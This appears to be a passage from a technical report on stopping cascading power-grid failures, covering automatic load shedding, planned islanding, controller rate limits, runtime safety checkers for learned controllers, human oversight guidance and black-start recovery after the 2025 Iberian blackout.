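Once a cascade has started, the fastest defences have to work without instructions from anyone, like the fixed switch that protects a power station's cooling water.

A defence helps only if measuring the problem, deciding what to do and acting are all finished before the next failure. In Texas in 2021, operators who were already shedding load needed about four minutes to order enough extra cuts to restore the frequency. A control room can rarely act faster than that, so any response needed sooner has to be automatic.

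| What happens next | Time available | What can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency falls to 49 hertz after a 5% loss of supply | about 3 seconds | relays and fast batteries |
| A continental grid breaks apart, as in 2006 | 15 seconds | automatic equipment |
| The next group of lines fails, in a typical recorded cascade | 10 to 20 minutes | a prepared control room |
| A power station runs out of cooling water | 12 hours, in the earlier example | repair crews and fuel trucks |

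The third row comes from outage data cited in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025). One event can span several rows. *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an event on 4 November 2006, when the planned switch-off of a double line in northern Germany overloaded the lines around it. Half an hour later those lines began to disconnect, and continental Europe's grid split into three within 15 seconds. Operators could have intervened in the half hour before the lines began to disconnect, but after that they had too little time to act.

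### Load shedding by frequency

Under-frequency load shedding needs no communication, because relays at substations measure the frequency and disconnect circuits in stages as it falls. In continental Europe the compulsory stages run from 49 to 48 hertz and add up to about 45% of demand. They worked in 2006, when the grid split into three parts and the western part was short of power. Relays there cut about 17,000 MW, and operators had rejoined all three parts within 38 minutes.

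A fixed scheme can cut too much when frequency falls quickly. Suppose a system loses 10% of its supply and nothing but the scheme responds. Each stage cuts demand equal to 7.5% of the system's capacity, the stages are 0.2 hertz apart, and a relay and its breaker take 0.15 seconds to act. If the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply full capacity for 4 seconds (H in the earlier formula), two stages operate and cut 15%. If H is 1 second, frequency passes the third threshold before the second cut takes effect, so the scheme cuts 22.5%. The surplus supply then drives frequency up, perhaps far enough to make generators disconnect.

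*AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding* (2025) argues for adaptive schemes partly for this reason and partly because demand behind the relays has become more erratic. *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) reports simulations of an adaptive scheme on a test system with six conventional generators. When inverters replaced five of them, frequency fell faster and further, but the optimised load cuts still stopped the fall. The cuts also avoided circuits that were sending power back to the grid.

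Load shedding fails when it doesn't address the cause of the shortage, as in Spain, where high voltage was disconnecting the generators. Power Magazine reports that the investigators suggest "reverse-power blocking" for circuits with a lot of rooftop solar. This stops a relay from cutting off a circuit while the circuit is supplying the grid, and is simpler than an optimiser. Neither reverse-power blocking nor an optimiser would spare a pumping station that a power station needs, unless someone had labelled it as essential.

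### Splitting the grid on purpose

Relays can also separate a failing region from its neighbours. During the Iberian collapse, relays disconnected the lines to France. This did not help Iberia, but it kept the blackout from spreading across the continent, according to heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

When a grid splits into islands, each one must immediately balance its own supply and demand. An island with 3,000 MW of demand and 2,400 MW of generation must cut 600 MW of demand within seconds. All three islands survived when the European grid split in 2006, but Italy in 2003 and the Iberian Peninsula in 2025 collapsed after separating. Shreedhar and colleagues modelled the effect on internet exchanges, the sites where networks pass traffic to each other. In their model, losing the 5% most central substations in Europe directly cut power to 0.1% of the exchange sites. Once the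 grid had split, the figure was 9% if islands survived as they did in 2006, and 52% if they collapsed as in the other two cases.

Planned islanding is meant to split the grid along a better boundary than the relays would produce by chance. In *Controlled Islanding and Reconnection with Stability Guarantees via Submodular Optimization*, Cheng and Clark (2026) assign a penalty to every line cut and every customer or generator lost, then look for the split that keeps the healthy islands stable at the lowest total penalty. The stability condition matters because an island can have enough power and still oscillate. Their numerical tests used simplified linear networks rather than a full model of a grid.

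Choosing where to split the system requires information that may be divided among several operators. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review, notes that one established technique needs detailed models of the power system, and describes another method that uses reinforcement learning to choose the split in real time. A learned method could be fast enough, but the operators would still have to agree beforehand on who may disconnect a line between them.

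Small generators commonly have to disconnect quickly if their part of the local grid is accidentally cut off, because a line that stays live can injure repair crews, as *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) explains. A planned island that depends on rooftop solar could therefore lose that supply just as it forms, unless the solar equipment can distinguish it from an accidental one.

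### Limits on how far and how fast a controller can act

An operator can limit the total change a controller may make and how fast it may make that change. ENTSO-E's panel found that some Spanish power plants without speed limits changed their output about as abruptly as a switch would, and it recommended smoothing such changes.

A speed limit also slows the corrections the grid needs. Suppose a 600 MW battery serves a grid with 10,000 MW of capacity and an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds. In the first case, the idle battery receives a faulty instruction to charge at full power, and a monitor stops it after 2 seconds. In the second, the grid loses a 600 MW power station and only the battery responds.

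| Speed limit | Extra demand from the faulty instruction | After the power station fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 MW | frequency barely falls |
| 120 MW per second | 240 MW | frequency falls to about 49.06 hertz |
| 60 MW per second | 120 MW | frequency reaches 49 hertz after 3.2 seconds and load shedding starts |

The strictest limit contains the fault best, but in the second case customers lose power even though the battery could have replaced the whole power station.

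A limit that depends on direction avoids much of this conflict. The battery could move quickly when that brings frequency back towards 50 hertz and slowly otherwise, which would slow the faulty instruction without delaying the rescue. The limit would not help against several controllers that overcorrect together, because each would be moving in the direction where fast movement is allowed.

Caps have a similar gap. A 50 MW cap on each of 20 batteries looks cautious, but together they can still move 1,000 MW.

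### A simple controller behind a learned one

Some systems pair a complicated controller with a simple one that engineers have verified, an arrangement called Simplex that the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. A monitor hands control to the simple controller when the system nears the edge of a permitted range. The handover has to come early enough for the simple controller to recover. In the water example, the fixed switch starts the pumps when the tank holds 8 hours of water. If the pumps took an hour to start, the switch would have to act at 9 hours to guarantee the same 8-hour reserve.

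*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports the closest test on a power grid. It uses a checker rather than a full replacement controller. The checker simulates each proposed action one step ahead and replaces it with no action if a line would overload. Malik ran 20 stress tests of up to 200 steps each on a simulated 14-bus grid with forced line outages.

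| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned, with checker | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level learned, with checker | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The checker tripled survival, but lines still reached 114% of their limits. Blocking a bad action can't relieve an overload that already exists, so a fallback needs to do more than block actions. The two-level design probably accounts for most of the improvement in the last row, since the checker hardly intervened.

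On a much larger simulated grid, every version survived all 200 steps with or without a checker, so that test showed no survival benefit from the checker. The paper is also a rough draft, with placeholder text for its figures and two different accounts of what replaces a blocked action. I would treat its numbers only as encouraging.

Malik tested a single controller and left groups of controllers to future work. The checker's forecast does not account for a second controller acting in the same step. Suppose a line has 100 MW to spare, and two controllers each want to send another 80 MW over it. Each checker approves because 80 MW fits, but the combined 160 MW overloads the line by 60 MW. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) lists system-wide interrupts, rollback and simpler fallback policies for groups of AI agents as open research problems.

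### Learned control during a cascade

Zhou and colleagues trained an agent to act in the minutes between one group of line failures and the next. At each step, it could disconnect one line or do nothing. Disconnecting a healthy line reroutes power and can relieve a line that is about to fail.

Zhou and colleagues compared 1,000 random simulated cascades with and without the agent on each of two standard test systems, with 14 and 118 buses. On the 118-bus system, the agent clearly reduced the number of failed lines and the number of steps in the cascade, but it only slightly reduced load shedding, the amount of power cut off from customers. They attribute this to the training reward, which gave less weight to lost load. The agent's most frequent action was to do nothing.

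The simulation disconnected overloaded lines at random, with a probability that rose to certainty at 150% of the limit, and included no other operator. Zhou and colleagues recommend a fast check of each action before anyone carries it out, and the 10 to 20 minutes would leave time for one.

Fixed relays have stopped real collapses, but learned emergency control has so far done so only in simulation, with one agent in charge.

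### When the fallbacks all act together

A non-AI example is a fallback once used in German solar panels that could have caused a blackout. Older rules required small installations to disconnect immediately if grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was harmless while there were few of them. After the solar boom, a slight rise in frequency on a sunny day could have disconnected far more generation than the 3,000 MW that continental Europe held in fast reserve, even with every installation following its rule. From 2012, Germany required grid operators to have the settings changed on several hundred thousand installations.

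Learned controllers could recreate the problem. Suppose the 20 batteries are each supplying 50 MW, and each stops if the grid frequency leaves the range covered by its training. They all measure the same frequency, so they stop together. On the 10,000 MW grid, losing their 1,000 MW makes the frequency, already outside its normal range, fall 0.6 hertz per second faster.

Equipment that is supporting the grid should not have switching off as its fallback. The batteries could instead revert to a droop rule, which would keep them supplying power as frequency fell. Spreading their thresholds over a range would also prevent a single large step in power output. If the batteries have 20 owners, no operator can arrange either change alone, so the coordinator would need to know each fallback as well as each controller. A joint test should include a run in which every fallback triggers at once.

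### Human oversight and manual operation

The main official advice on this is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency published on 3 December 2025 with partner agencies from seven countries in all. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice most relevant to cascades is this:

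- Limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, since "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".
- Set thresholds at which the system goes back to non-AI control, and make sure it can revert to conventional automation or manual operation.
- Plan in advance how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails.
- Don't use large language models for safety decisions.
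- Keep staff able to run the plant without AI, and train them to check its output against other sensors or their own senses.

CISA warns that AI can raise the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly. Its guidance is voluntary, and 20 owners could all follow it and still choose fallbacks that trigger together.

Its advice on human involvement suits decisions that take minutes. A person can't approve anything in the first three seconds after a power station fails. People can still control a system that acts this quickly by setting its limits beforehand and deciding afterwards whether to leave it switched on.

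Manual operation can work when computers fail. After a cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews drove to substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within hours. But the number of crews limits how quickly this can be done. If a water utility has 40 pumping stations and eight crews, and each visit takes two hours, the last stations wait ten hours. Any tank there that holds less than ten hours of water would run out before then.

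CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Skill is harder to measure than the number of crews, but a company could count how many people have run the system by hand in the past year and use regular drills to keep that number up.

### Restarting without outside power

Most large power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps and fans have to run first. Restarting a dead grid, called a black start, therefore begins with a few stations that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric ones. The first station energises a line to a larger station, and operators then connect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand equal. In an isolated section of grid with 200 MW of capacity, for example, connecting a 20 MW district disturbs the frequency as much as losing a tenth of the generation.

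To restore power in Spain, operators re-energised the first line from France at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the link from Morocco at 13:04, while they attempted black starts at several hydroelectric stations, according to ENTSO-E (2025). Black starts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalucía, which then had to wait for power from neighbouring areas, Power Magazine reports. Solar and wind plants that operators could not control made some electrical islands unstable. The transmission grid was fully restored at about 04:00, and by 07:00 it was supplying 99.95% of demand, according to Red Eléctrica (2025).

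Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the expert panel on the blackout, considered the recovery quite rapid, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. The panel still wanted compulsory black-start tests and joint training every three years, and clear rules for when solar plants may reconnect.

Cheng and Clark point out that two islands that are stable separately may become unstable once a line connects them, much like the controllers in earlier sections. Their method waits until both islands have settled, then checks whether the combination would be stable before closing the line.

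These measures all depend on people being able to talk to one another. In Spain, the transmission operators' voice systems kept working, but those of some local grid companies and power stations failed, which slowed the restart. The panel recommended at least 24 hours of backup for voice and data links that do not use public networks.

An AI service in a distant data centre normally depends on those public networks. Shreedhar and colleagues report that data centres in Spain and Portugal switched to backup power and kept running, but traffic at four large internet exchanges there fell by 33% to 70%. Rerouting may not help, because traffic mostly moves to nearby sites, which are often on the same failing grid. In their tests of a cascade across four metropolitan areas, 7% to 40% of the monitored addresses in each area were rerouted to another of the four areas before they reached a working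 site.

A restart plan therefore has to work without cloud-based AI, even if operators expect to use it. Data centres can also run out of fuel, because the industry standard requires them to store only enough for 12 hours. A Spanish site with that much fuel and no delivery would have shut down at about half past midnight, several hours before the grid was fully restored.
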